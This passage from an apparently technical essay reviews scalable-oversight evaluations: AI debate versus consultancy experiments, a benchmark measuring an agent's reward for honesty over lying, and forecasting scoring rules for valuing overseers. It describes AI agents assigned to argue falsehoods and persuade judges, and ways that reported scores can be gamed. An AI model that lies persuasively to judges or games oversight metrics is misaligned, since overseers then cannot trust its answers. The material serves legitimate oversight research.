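This gives the reported 74% at h = 0.5 and matches debate's 84% when h is about 0.86. If the expert defended the correct answer more often than that, consultancy would beat debate, and so would always believing the expert. The calculation assumes that judges would be as suspicious of a consultant who picks its own side as of one who is assigned a side, and that the expert's own errors would be no harder to spot than wrong answers it is assigned to defend.

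Many AI systems are near that level on the questions researchers use. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the consultant's own choice was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. On the questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with a version of debate in which one debater picks its side. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

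The totals don't show an important trade-off. Judges mostly accepted whatever an open consultant argued, so they did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. With debate, they rejected more of the AI's correct choices but caught many more of its mistakes. Open consultancy therefore looks better on a test where the AI is usually right, while debate may be worth more where the AI is often wrong or has a reason to mislead the judge.

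### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using judge accuracy to measure oversight. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer on more than 90% of the arithmetic questions they tried. A judge who always believed it would be right equally often, and could easily beat a weak judge who tried to check the arguments, even though nobody would be overseeing the AI.

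OpenTrust is the deference baseline, and its 90% accuracy is an advantage for someone who only wants correct answers today. The objection matters more for training, because if developers reward an AI whenever the judge believes it, and the judge believes everything, the AI earns the same reward for lying as for telling the truth.

The other half of the critique concerns the baselines. A judge working alone often has less information than one who hears a debate, so beating that judge may show only that information helps. Random consultancy was meant to fix this, but its judge hears only one side, which is wrong half the time. Showing that hearing both sides every time is better has some value, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two serious procedures.

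Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. For each question, they run the procedure twice, once with the AI agent on each side, and calculate

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer when the agent argues for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the false answer when the agent argues for that. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. Suppose that a judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. Using natural logarithms, the difference is

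ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = −0.22 + 0.51 = 0.29.

An OpenTrust judge gives both agents a probability of 1, so the difference in log probability is zero, as it should be for a judge who never rewards honesty. If the judge answers alone, the agent can't influence the result, and p(false) is 1 − p(true). If that judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.6, the difference is ln 0.6 − ln 0.4 = 0.41. An agent rewarded for agreeing with this mediocre judge has more reason to be truthful than the agent in the first example.

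Judge accuracy depends on how often the agent tells the truth, but the agent score difference does not. In the 0.8 and 0.6 example, the judge sides with the agent in both runs, so the judge is right exactly as often as the agent is truthful. That is 50% of the time in random consultancy, 90% with a mostly honest agent and 0% with an agent that always lies. The score difference is 0.29 in all three cases.

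To predict what an agent would do, the researchers suppose that it argues for the truth with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−D/β)),

where D is the agent score difference and β is lower for agents that respond more strongly to reward. With D = 0.29 and β = 1, the agent tells the truth 57% of the time. With β = 0.1 it does so 95% of the time. A small advantage for honesty may thus have little effect on a weakly trained agent and a large one on an agent trained hard. A positive average can also hide questions on which lying pays, and a strongly trained agent would learn to lie on those. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

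They tested the measure on 100 grade-school arithmetic problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and three models from 2024 as agents, some of which had a calculator. To avoid infinite scores, they replaced the logarithms with terms based on the Brier loss. Their formula simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)], so the example above would score 0.4.

| Procedure | Agent score difference, Brier version |
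|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate looks far better than consultancy but only a little better than having the judge answer alone. Converted back to probabilities, the scores show that the judge gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.81 alone and about 0.85 after a debate. With only 100 questions, the true difference could easily be smaller or larger. The arithmetic was also easy enough that the judge could do much of it without help.

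Consultancy's very low score is harder to interpret. The judge did much better after reading one argument than after questioning the AI that made it, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. But the instructions also differed. The researchers told consultants to answer questions "with the sole goal of convincing" the judge, while agents that made a single argument got the debaters' instructions. To show that the conversation caused the low score, an experiment would have to keep the instructions the same.

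The new measure still requires ground truth, because someone has to know which run has the truthful agent. It also depends on today's models lying convincingly when told to.

### Debate against open consultancy

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not force any model to lie. In their debates, a model called the proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A second model, the critic, decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker judge then rules on whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. The judge sees the whole problem in both cases, so the debaters have no hidden text to quote.

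The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with hidden tests and solutions as the answer keys. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for wrong solutions combines the share of rejected solutions that are wrong with the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for correct solutions. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 43%.

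Debate improved on open consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judge. In the other two, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither significantly. Most of the gain came from catching wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have approved.

In the three pairings that improved, the critic told right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge did when it saw the solution without any arguments. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage. A review of the transcripts found that the judges that improved usually checked the critic's points themselves. With a critic present, the other judges checked less and tended to summarise what each side had said. The pairings that didn't improve fell short on both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking, so these five pairings can't show which matters more, and Elasky and colleagues treat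 their explanation as a hypothesis.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after seeing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The experiment therefore shows that a good critic is valuable, but it gives little evidence that the judge could tell when a critic was wrong. Testing that would require critics that sometimes mislead, and a baseline that always adopts the critic's verdict.

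Dropping every speech after the critic's opening verdict made no measurable difference. Adding a second consultant, who independently solved the problem and defended an answer, did not significantly help one pairing on the programming problems, and it made another worse. This setup is also called double consultancy, but unlike in Arnesen and colleagues' version, the two consultants may defend the same answer. The second consultant's failure to help suggests that the critic's benefit on these problems did not come simply from extra computing or text.

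Elasky and colleagues also reran one of the programming pairings on the same debate transcripts, with a stronger judge and with simpler instructions. The judge's original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding.

| Judge and instructions | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original instructions | 69.2% | 83.3% | +14.0 |
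| Smaller judge, simpler instructions | 77.4% | 84.7% | +7.3 |
| Larger judge, original instructions | 80.5% | 83.7% | +3.3 |
| Larger judge, simpler instructions | 82.0% | 83.9% | +1.9 |

(Some gains differ by 0.1 from the result of subtracting the scores because of rounding.) The gain shrinks from 14.0 points to 1.9, which is no longer significant, and nearly all of the change comes from a higher baseline, since debate's own score barely moves. With the smaller judge, half of the original gain came from instructions that made the judge worse at open consultancy. However, simpler instructions lowered almost every score for a different family of models.

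### The judge's own prior

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used each participant's initial answer as the baseline. They collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, on subjects such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and exoplanets. Participants chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended a preassigned statement, and answered the same question again.

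| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

Accuracy rose by a significant 16.3 points after debate and fell by 2.5 points after consultancy, which was not significant. Measured by these changes, debate beats consultancy by 18.8 points, but the debate group started 10 points lower. Debate's lead in the accuracy of final answers is 8.9 points, which could easily be chance because groups this small give a standard error of nearly 8 points.

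Carro and colleagues tried to balance each group between people who began with a correct general belief about the topic and people who began with a false one. The consultancy group still had a larger share of people with correct beliefs (48 of 80, compared with 47 of 92 in the debate group). This explains only about 2 points of the 10-point gap between the groups at the start. Most of the rest comes from people with false general beliefs, who started at 20% in the debate group and 37.5% in the consultancy group.

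A group that starts with a low score has more room to improve, even without hearing any arguments. If some participants guessed both times, a group that started at 41% would drift up towards 50%, while a group at 51% would stay where it was. To measure this drift, the researchers would have needed a control group that answered twice without hearing any arguments, but they had none. Their other three experiments also included debates, two of them followed by group discussion.

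The number of people who changed their minds suggests how large the drift could have been. In the debate group, 23 people switched. If they had all been guessing again, about 13 or 14 would have moved from wrong to right and 9 or 10 the other way, for a net gain of about 4 points. The actual split was 19 to 4, so new guesses are unlikely to explain the whole 16 points. But some people may also have read the statements more carefully on a second look or thought of a relevant fact, and only a control group could show how much that contributed.

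The prior baseline also works only if the question stays the same. In one experiment, participants read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. Their earlier answers concerned a different question, so Carro and colleagues compared the participants' 58.4% accuracy with chance instead and found no significant difference.

Researchers can influence an AI judge's prior through instructions. Without instructions about what to believe, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 91.8% of questions before a debate and 91.3% after it. When the researchers instructed it to begin with a true belief about the topic in half the runs and a false one in the other half, its accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Because the model already answered most questions correctly without the instruction, this gain may largely reflect how readily it stops following the instruction rather than its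 learning something new.

### What survives without an answer key

The researchers knew the correct answers in all of these experiments. An evaluator who doesn't know the answers can still choose a procedure that did well on questions with known answers and hope that its advantage carries over. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that some procedures may do well only in fields where ground truth is available. Elasky and colleagues present their result for code and puzzles only as a reason to test debate on work that is harder to check, such as experimental design.

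On the new questions, the evaluator can measure how much a procedure changes the judge's answers and confidence, but Carro and colleagues' results show how misleading that can be. Debate changed the answers of 25% of participants and raised average confidence by about 10 points, while consultancy changed 42.5% of answers and raised confidence by 16 points. Without the answer key, consultancy would look more effective, even though slightly fewer people were right at the end. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that consultancy made some people more confident about COVID-19 claims they still judged incorrectly.

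Running a consultancy twice, once for each answer, gives the evaluator more information. Suppose the earlier judge is choosing between answers A and B, and nobody knows which is true. The judge gives A a probability of 0.8 when the agent argues for A, and gives B 0.6 when the agent argues for B. The agent score difference is +0.29 if A is true and −0.29 if B is true, so the evaluator knows its size but not its sign.

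The two runs can still show that a judge is too easy to persuade. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions the judge sides with the consultant whichever answer it defends. The judge is then right in one run and wrong in the other on each of those 60, so accuracy on them is 50% whichever answers are correct. On the other 40, the judge gives the same answer in both runs and might be right on anywhere from none to all of them. Overall accuracy under random consultancy must therefore be between 30% and 70%. If the judge followed the consultant on 95 questions, accuracy could not exceed 52.5%, and the evaluator could reject the procedure without knowing any of the correct answers.

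An evaluator can detect some of a debate judge's errors without ground truth by swapping the order in which the judge sees the two sides. If the swap reverses the verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, though a judge whose verdicts stay the same may still be consistently wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debate than under the other procedures.

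## Scoring the difference with relative measures from forecasting

Forecasters rarely judge a score on its own, because questions differ so much in difficulty. A Brier loss of 0.10 is terrible for a forecast of whether the sun will rise tomorrow but excellent for a forecast of a close election. Forecasters therefore compare each forecast with a baseline on the same question. An evaluator of oversight can do the same, using the AI system's own forecast as the baseline.

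All of these comparisons need an outcome or a substitute for one, and the formulas below will produce a number however bad the substitute is. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public leaderboard for AI forecasters, takes many questions from prediction markets and similar sites. Until such a question resolves, the leaderboard scores forecasts against a substitute, the crowd's forecast from the day before. During that time nobody can beat the crowd, and a forecaster who correctly spots the crowd's mistake gets a worse score for it.

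### The difference on the same items

Suppose that on item i the AI system gives a probability pᵢ, the overseer changes it to qᵢ, and the outcome oᵢ is 1 or 0. The average gain in Brier loss over N items is

D = (1/N) Σ [(pᵢ − oᵢ)² − (qᵢ − oᵢ)²].

For example, the AI might give three code changes a 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60 probability of containing a bug, and the overseer might revise these to 0.60, 0.05 and 0.40. If only the first change has a bug, the gains are 0.33, 0.0075 and 0.20, and their average, D, is 0.18. The log-score version averages ln(overseer's probability / AI's probability), using the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome for each change, and equals 0.38 here.

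Three items are too few to prove anything. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a limit on how much luck can contribute. If the root-mean-square difference between two forecasters' probabilities is δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier losses over N questions is less than δ/√N. With δ = 0.1 and 100 questions, this limit is 0.01, so a difference above 0.02 is unlikely to be luck.

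Even a perfect overseer, who moves each forecast to the event's true probability, has an expected gain of only δ², or 0.01 in this example. An experiment needs up to 4/δ² = 400 items to bring two standard deviations of the average gain down to 0.01. If the overseer typically moves the forecast by 0.05, it needs up to 1,600. Fewer items are enough when most outcomes are predictable, but real overseers are imperfect, which raises the number needed.

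Averages can hide rare, severe errors. Suppose an AI system estimates the probability of a severe security flaw in each of 1,000 code changes. It assigns 0.05 to each of the 999 sound changes and 0.60 to the one flawed change. The overseer lowers these to 0.01 and 0.10. The overseer gains 0.0024 on each sound change, or 2.40 in total, and loses 0.65 on the flawed one. D is positive, and the log score improves as well. But a company that investigates every change rated above 0.5 would catch the flaw with the AI's estimates and miss it with the overseer's.

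Making missed flaws count more in the score rewards overseers for overstating the probability of a flaw. If a miss has weight w, an overseer who believes the probability is t gets the best expected score by reporting wt/(wt + 1 − t). For t = 0.01 and w = 100, that is about 50%. To keep reports honest, the weights have to depend on things known beforehand, such as whether the change touches the payment system. Alternatively, the evaluator can score the probabilities without extra weights, calculate the losses from the decisions they lead to, and list the severe misses separately.

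The log score has the opposite problem, because a single item can outweigh all the others. Suppose that on 99 items the overseer raises the probability of the actual outcome from 0.80 to 0.85, for a total gain of 6.0. On the hundredth, the overseer lowers it from 0.80 to 0.001 and loses 6.7, so the total value of oversight is negative. The usual fix is to limit how extreme a forecast can be, but here a limit of 0.01 would reduce that loss to 4.4 and make the total positive. The evaluator should therefore set the limit before seeing any results. The Brier loss gives a positive total without any limit.

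The better choice of the two depends on whether confident mistakes are that harmful. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses log scores because it particularly wants good forecasts of unlikely events with serious consequences. The same reason applies to an overseer who watches for disasters, but less to one who corrects spelling.

### Forecast value added

Businesses have for years measured something very close to the value of oversight. In a typical supply-chain company, software forecasts how much of each product customers will buy, and a planner then adjusts the numbers by hand. Forecast value added is the error before a step minus the error after it. If the software predicts sales of 120, the planner changes this to 110 and the company sells 100, the error falls from 20 to 10, so the planner's forecast value added is 10 units. Companies often test the software the same way, against a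 naive forecast such as last month's sales, to check that each step is worth its cost.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

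An evaluator of AI oversight could break down corrections by size and direction in the same way. If small corrections mostly do harm, telling overseers to change the AI's answer only when they have a substantial objection would improve results and save time. The evaluator would have to test that rule on items that weren't used to choose the cut-off.

Supply-chain forecasting differs in two ways from overseeing AI without ground truth. The companies find out what they sold within weeks or months. Planners also adjust forecasts, at least ostensibly, because they know about exceptional circumstances that the software doesn't account for, such as a coming promotion. A person who oversees a more capable AI system may have no such private knowledge, so they can probably add less than the planners' record suggests.

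### Skill scores

A gain of 0.05 in Brier loss means more when the baseline's loss is 0.06 than when it is 0.25. The skill score takes account of this by expressing the gain as a share of the baseline's loss:

skill = 1 − (loss with the overseer) / (baseline loss).

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for an overseer who does no better than the baseline, and negative for one who does worse. If the AI's loss is 0.20 and the overseer reduces it to 0.15, the skill score is 0.25. The score makes it easier to compare oversight across subjects of different difficulty.

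Skill scores can mislead when the baseline is nearly perfect. If the AI's loss is 0.02 and the overseer raises it to 0.03, the skill score is −50%, although the harm is only a fifth as large as the gain in the first example. An evaluator who averages the two percentages would report −12.5%. But if both examples cover the same number of items, the overseer reduced the combined loss from 0.22 to 0.18, a skill score of +18%. Evaluators should therefore add up the losses before dividing.

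Calculating a skill score for each item separately and then averaging is even worse, because it pushes overseers to agree with a confident AI. Suppose the AI says 0.9 and the overseer believes the true probability is 0.5. If the event happens, the AI's loss is only 0.01, so the overseer's own loss is divided by a tiny number and looks enormous. If it doesn't happen, the divisor is 0.81. The overseer gets the best expected score by reporting

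0.5 × 0.81 / (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 99%,

which is more confident than the AI. An overseer paid on this basis would make the AI's overconfidence worse in exactly the cases where oversight ought to help.

### Performance gap recovered

Research on scalable oversight has its own version of the skill score. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured the performance gap recovered,

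PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the weak supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model reaches 70% with weak supervision, the PGR is 50%.

When the ceiling is 100%, PGR is the skill score for error rates. Bowman and colleagues' participants gained 18.2 of a possible 42.8 points on MMLU by consulting the model, so they recovered 43% of the gap, which is the same as cutting their errors by 43%.

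PGR is unreliable when the gap between the weak score and the ceiling is small. If the weak score is 60%, the ceiling 62% and the result 63%, the PGR is 150%. A result above the ceiling may be legitimate, since a measured ceiling is only what one particular arrangement achieved. But if each score has a standard error of one point, the true ceiling could easily be 61% or 63%, and the PGR would then be 300% or 100%. Capping the PGR at 100% would hide the problem. It is better to report all three scores and calculate the PGR only when the gap is several times its standard error.

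PGR also has every weakness of its baseline. With the AI's accuracy as the ceiling, participants in Study 1 of *Confirmation bias* recovered 16 of 20 points. That 80% looks like successful oversight even though participants would have recovered 100% by deferring to the AI.

Finally, an evaluator usually needs correct answers to establish the ceiling. Without them, the evaluator can guess at a ceiling, but then the percentage depends on the guess. For example, a 6-point gain is 60% of the gap if the guessed ceiling is 10 points above the baseline, but 30% if it is 20 points above.

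### Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus publishes two relative scores, both built on the log score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the Baseline score for a yes-or-no question as

100 × [ln p − ln 0.5] / ln 2,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The platform deliberately compares people with a flat guess that is easy to beat, because it wants a score that they can reliably raise with effort.

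An overseer can have a Baseline score well above zero while making the AI's forecasts worse. If the AI gives 90% to something that happens and the overseer lowers the forecast to 80%, the overseer scores +68, but the AI's original forecast would have scored +85.

The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question:

100 × [ln p − (1/N) Σ ln pᵢ],

where N is the number of other forecasters and pᵢ is the probability that each of them gave to the actual outcome. It is the average difference in log score, multiplied by 100, so across all the forecasters on a question the Peer scores add up to zero. Suppose an overseer gives 70% to something that happens.

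| The two other forecasters said | Overseer's Baseline score | Overseer's Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | +48.5 | +24.5 |
| 80% and 90% | +48.5 | −19.2 |

The overseer's forecast is the same in both rows. If a company ranks its reviewers by Peer score, an average reviewer's score will therefore fall when the company hires better reviewers. To measure the value of oversight, the evaluator should put only the chosen baseline in the pool. If the baseline is the AI system alone, the formula becomes 100 × ln(q/p), which is again the paired difference in log score.

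### What a lead of 0.26 points means

Metaculus uses the two-party version in FutureEval, a series of tournaments that compare professional forecasters with AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, this is the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 60.0% and giving it 59.8%.

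The difference is far from significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the results are compatible with either team being better by up to about 6 points. They don't show that the two teams are within a quarter of a point of each other. The evidence for a change over time is stronger, because the professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did.

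The choice of opponent matters here too. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, while a team of the ten best trailed by 0.26. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places. The relevant comparison therefore depends on whether someone can combine ten good bots or has to pick one.

A head-to-head score also leaves out how accurate either side was. The difference would be the same whether both teams gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 95% or both gave them 30%. An organisation deciding whether to rely on the forecasts at all would need the absolute scores.

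More importantly for oversight, a tie doesn't show whether the professionals could improve on the bots' forecasts. Imagine two events that both happen. The professionals give them 90% and 50%, and the bots give them 50% and 90%. The head-to-head score is zero, but averaging the forecasts gives 70% for both events and beats each team by 4.3 points per question. If the two teams had given identical forecasts, the score would also be zero, but combining them would add nothing. To find out which case is closer to reality, one would have to show the professionals the bots' forecasts and score their revisions.

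### When overseers see different items

Everything so far assumes that the overseer and the baseline face the same items. But a senior reviewer may get all the difficult cases, and a new AI system may face questions that didn't exist when people last took the test. Suppose reviewer A has an average Brier loss of 0.05 and reviewer B has 0.20. If other people average 0.08 on A's cases and 0.25 on B's, A beats them by 0.03 and B by 0.05, so B is probably the better reviewer.

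Researchers estimate a question's difficulty in several ways. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average loss of all the systems that answered the question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the loss of a crowd forecast, which is the median forecast of the last 11 people to answer before the forecaster did. *An IRT forecasting model* uses statistics from exam design to account for both a question's difficulty and how well it separates good forecasters from bad ones.

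ForecastBench calculates

adjusted loss = loss − difficulty of the question + average difficulty,

as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out. For questions generated from datasets, such as economic statistics, the difficulty is an estimate from the losses of all the methods that answered. The calculation treats each loss as the sum of a forecaster's general level, the question's difficulty and noise. This works only if the sets of questions overlap, directly or through other forecasters. If A and B share no cases and nobody else has worked on both sets, the data can't show whether B had harder cases or was simply worse. An evaluator can prevent this cheaply by giving every overseer some of the same items.

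For market questions on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, a question's difficulty is the Brier loss of the market price. The adjustment turns the score into a paired difference from the market, which is the deference baseline for anyone who can look up the price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and after correcting for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The comparison slightly disadvantages the entries because the leaderboard uses the price on the day forecasts are due, while participants saw the price from ten days earlier. On the same questions, the older price had a Brier loss of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077.

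ForecastBench also ran its own models with and without the older price. It reports results on the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100 × (1 − √average Brier loss). Constant guesses of 50% score 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but Dominus calculates that submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Like the people who questioned GPT-3.5, the models did much better with help than without it, though worse than if they had just copied the help.

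The adjustment seems to work fairly well in simulations. Dominus reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, simulated forecasters of known ability and checked how closely each scoring method reproduced their true ranking. The correlation was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted loss, 0.81 for the Peer score, 0.78 for a skill score and 0.64 for the plain Brier loss.

The weak point of relative measures is the assumption that a forecaster's advantage over the baseline is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus sorted 423,396 forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%, and found that the average forecaster did better relative to the market when the market was uncertain. The average forecaster's score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the most and the least certain prices. Superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments,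 beat the market by 0.017 on 57 questions (0.083 against 0.100, a skill score of 17%). A participant could therefore gain more from a favourable mix of questions than the superforecasters gained from their skill. However, strong forecasters' results depended less on the market's certainty, and correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006.

Adding back the average difficulty makes a forecaster's score change with the difficulty of the questions, even when their advantage over the market doesn't. The superforecasters gave all their forecasts in July 2024, and their adjusted advantage over the market has stayed at 0.017. Yet their published Brier Index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, because newer questions raised the average difficulty by over a third. Reporting the difference itself would have avoided this. Paying overseers by the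 index would also reward exaggeration, because on a single question it reduces to the absolute gap between forecast and outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute at first described the index as strictly proper and corrected this after a reader objected, but the index's rankings are unaffected.

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, publicly disagreed about how far the adjustment can be trusted. In July, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had already objected that the AI systems and the superforecasters had answered entirely different questions two years apart. The Institute concedes that its comparison is a statistical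 extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to ask superforecasters again in autumn 2026. A new round in which both groups answer the same questions is the right remedy. Until then, the parity claim depends on the 2024 and 2026 questions differing only in ways that the adjustment captures, which nobody can check from the scores alone.

### How overseers can exploit a relative score

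People and AI systems change their behaviour when a score affects their pay, reputation or training. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) lists ways forecasters can do well on a platform without being useful to it, and most of these ways also apply to overseers.

The simplest strategy is to copy the baseline. An overseer who repeats the AI's probability scores zero on every item, whatever the outcome. Metaculus illustrated an older scoring system with a bot that always copied the median forecast and scored zero on every question. This score is correct because the overseer changed nothing. But an overseer who spends an hour carefully checking the work and agrees with it gets the same score as one who never opens the file.

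Under Peer scores, a forecaster can even get a positive score by copying others. Suppose two people say 50% and 90%, and a third submits their average, 70%. The third person scores +4 if the event happens and +29 if it doesn't. The average of several forecasts always scores at least as well as the forecasts do on average, so it is easier to outscore a pool of individuals than their combined forecast. Sempere and Lawsen thought that under the points system Metaculus used at the time, someone could reach its top 100 within months by thoughtlessly submitting the community's median.

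Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a fix used in many tournament questions, where the community's forecast is hidden at first and forecasts made during that period can count for more. An evaluator could likewise hide the AI's answer until the overseer has recorded a judgment. This takes extra time and may change how the overseer then treats the AI's answer, so it measures a slightly different procedure from the one in which people see the answer immediately.

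If the score is an average, choosing easy items also improves it. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier loss of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability is between 20% and 80% to protect that average, even if they know the probability exactly. Subtracting a baseline changes which items it helps to skip but doesn't remove the incentive to skip. If an overseer's average gain is 0.05 per item, reviewing an item with an expected gain of 0.02 lowers the average, even though the review improves the results. When the crowd's forecast is 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, the gain is only 0.0025, well below what good forecasters typically achieve.

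The evaluator can assign the items instead of letting overseers choose, or add up the gains and count a skipped item as zero. The second option fits oversight well, because skipping an item usually means that the AI's output goes through unchanged. ForecastBench does something similar for market questions, replacing a missing forecast with the crowd's. Totals reward volume, which Metaculus accepts for one of its leaderboards. It says it sums Baseline scores to recognise people who answer many questions, and averages Peer scores to recognise people who research a few deeply. An organisation usually cares about the total gain from its overseers minus the cost of their time.

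Prizes for the best few overseers reward gambling. Suppose ten overseers all correctly believe that an event has a 50% chance, and the one with the lowest Brier loss wins a prize. If everyone is honest, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If one overseer says 100% instead while the others stay honest, that overseer wins half the time, even though their expected loss rises from 0.25 to 0.50. The effect is smaller in realistic tournaments, but it remains. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one forecaster knew the true probability distributions. Against 30 others, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting the distributions honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of them.

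The advantage shrinks with more questions, because a gamble on any one of them matters less. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets. Metaculus now divides the prize money among forecasters with positive total Peer scores, in proportion to the square of each total. It considers this essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. With only a few, squaring still favours risk. For example, a certain total of 10 points earns 100 shares, while an even chance of 0 or 20 points earns 200 on average.

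Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that seven of the ten leading Metaculus forecasters they looked at had commented on 15% of their questions or fewer. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less after realising that it was better not to share, especially when there was prize money. A code reviewer who finds a reliable sign of a certain kind of bug has the same reason to keep quiet if only the top reviewer gets a bonus. Rewarding the whole group for its combined result removes this motive, though individual reviewers then have less reason to work hard.

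The largest distortion comes from cases that resolve early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". Good Judgment Open, Good Judgment's public platform, averaged each forecaster's loss over the time the question had been open. The first two weeks therefore made up the whole score if the event happened, but only 2/52 of it if it didn't. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that the best strategy for a forecaster who believed 10% was to report 74% for the first two weeks.

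Good Judgment replied that it had pointed out the problem during the US government forecasting tournament that made its method famous, but the other participants voted against fixing it. The platform its professional superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule. Metaculus avoids the problem by averaging scores over the whole scheduled period and assigning a score of zero to the time after an early resolution.

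Oversight has many questions of this form, such as whether a code change will cause a failure within a year. After one month, the only settled cases are the changes that have already failed. An evaluator who scores overseers on those cases will rank the most alarmist overseer highest until the year ends, when the changes that did not fail can also be scored.

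## Using a more careful judge as the reference

When an outcome won't arrive in time, the evaluator can pay someone to judge the same items more carefully than the overseer could. A senior engineer might spend a day on a code change that a reviewer approved in ten minutes. Doing this for every change would be too expensive, so the evaluator pays for careful verdicts on a random sample and uses them as the reference.

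The sample should be random because the items that look doubtful enough to send to an expert aren't typical. Overseers shouldn't know which items are in it, or they may save their effort for those. The sample also has to be large enough to keep the standard error small. If an overseer corrects 15 of the AI's answers in every hundred yes-or-no questions and changes 5 right answers to wrong ones, the value of oversight is 10 percentage points. The standard error of that estimate is about 4.4 points with a sample of 100 items and about 2.2 with 400, assuming that the expert is always right.

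### Predicting a researcher's verdicts

An exploratory experiment on Foretold, an online prediction platform, used this approach with human participants only. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for spot-checking books, chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One claim was that Britain's legal climate before the Industrial Revolution favoured industry more than continental Europe's did.

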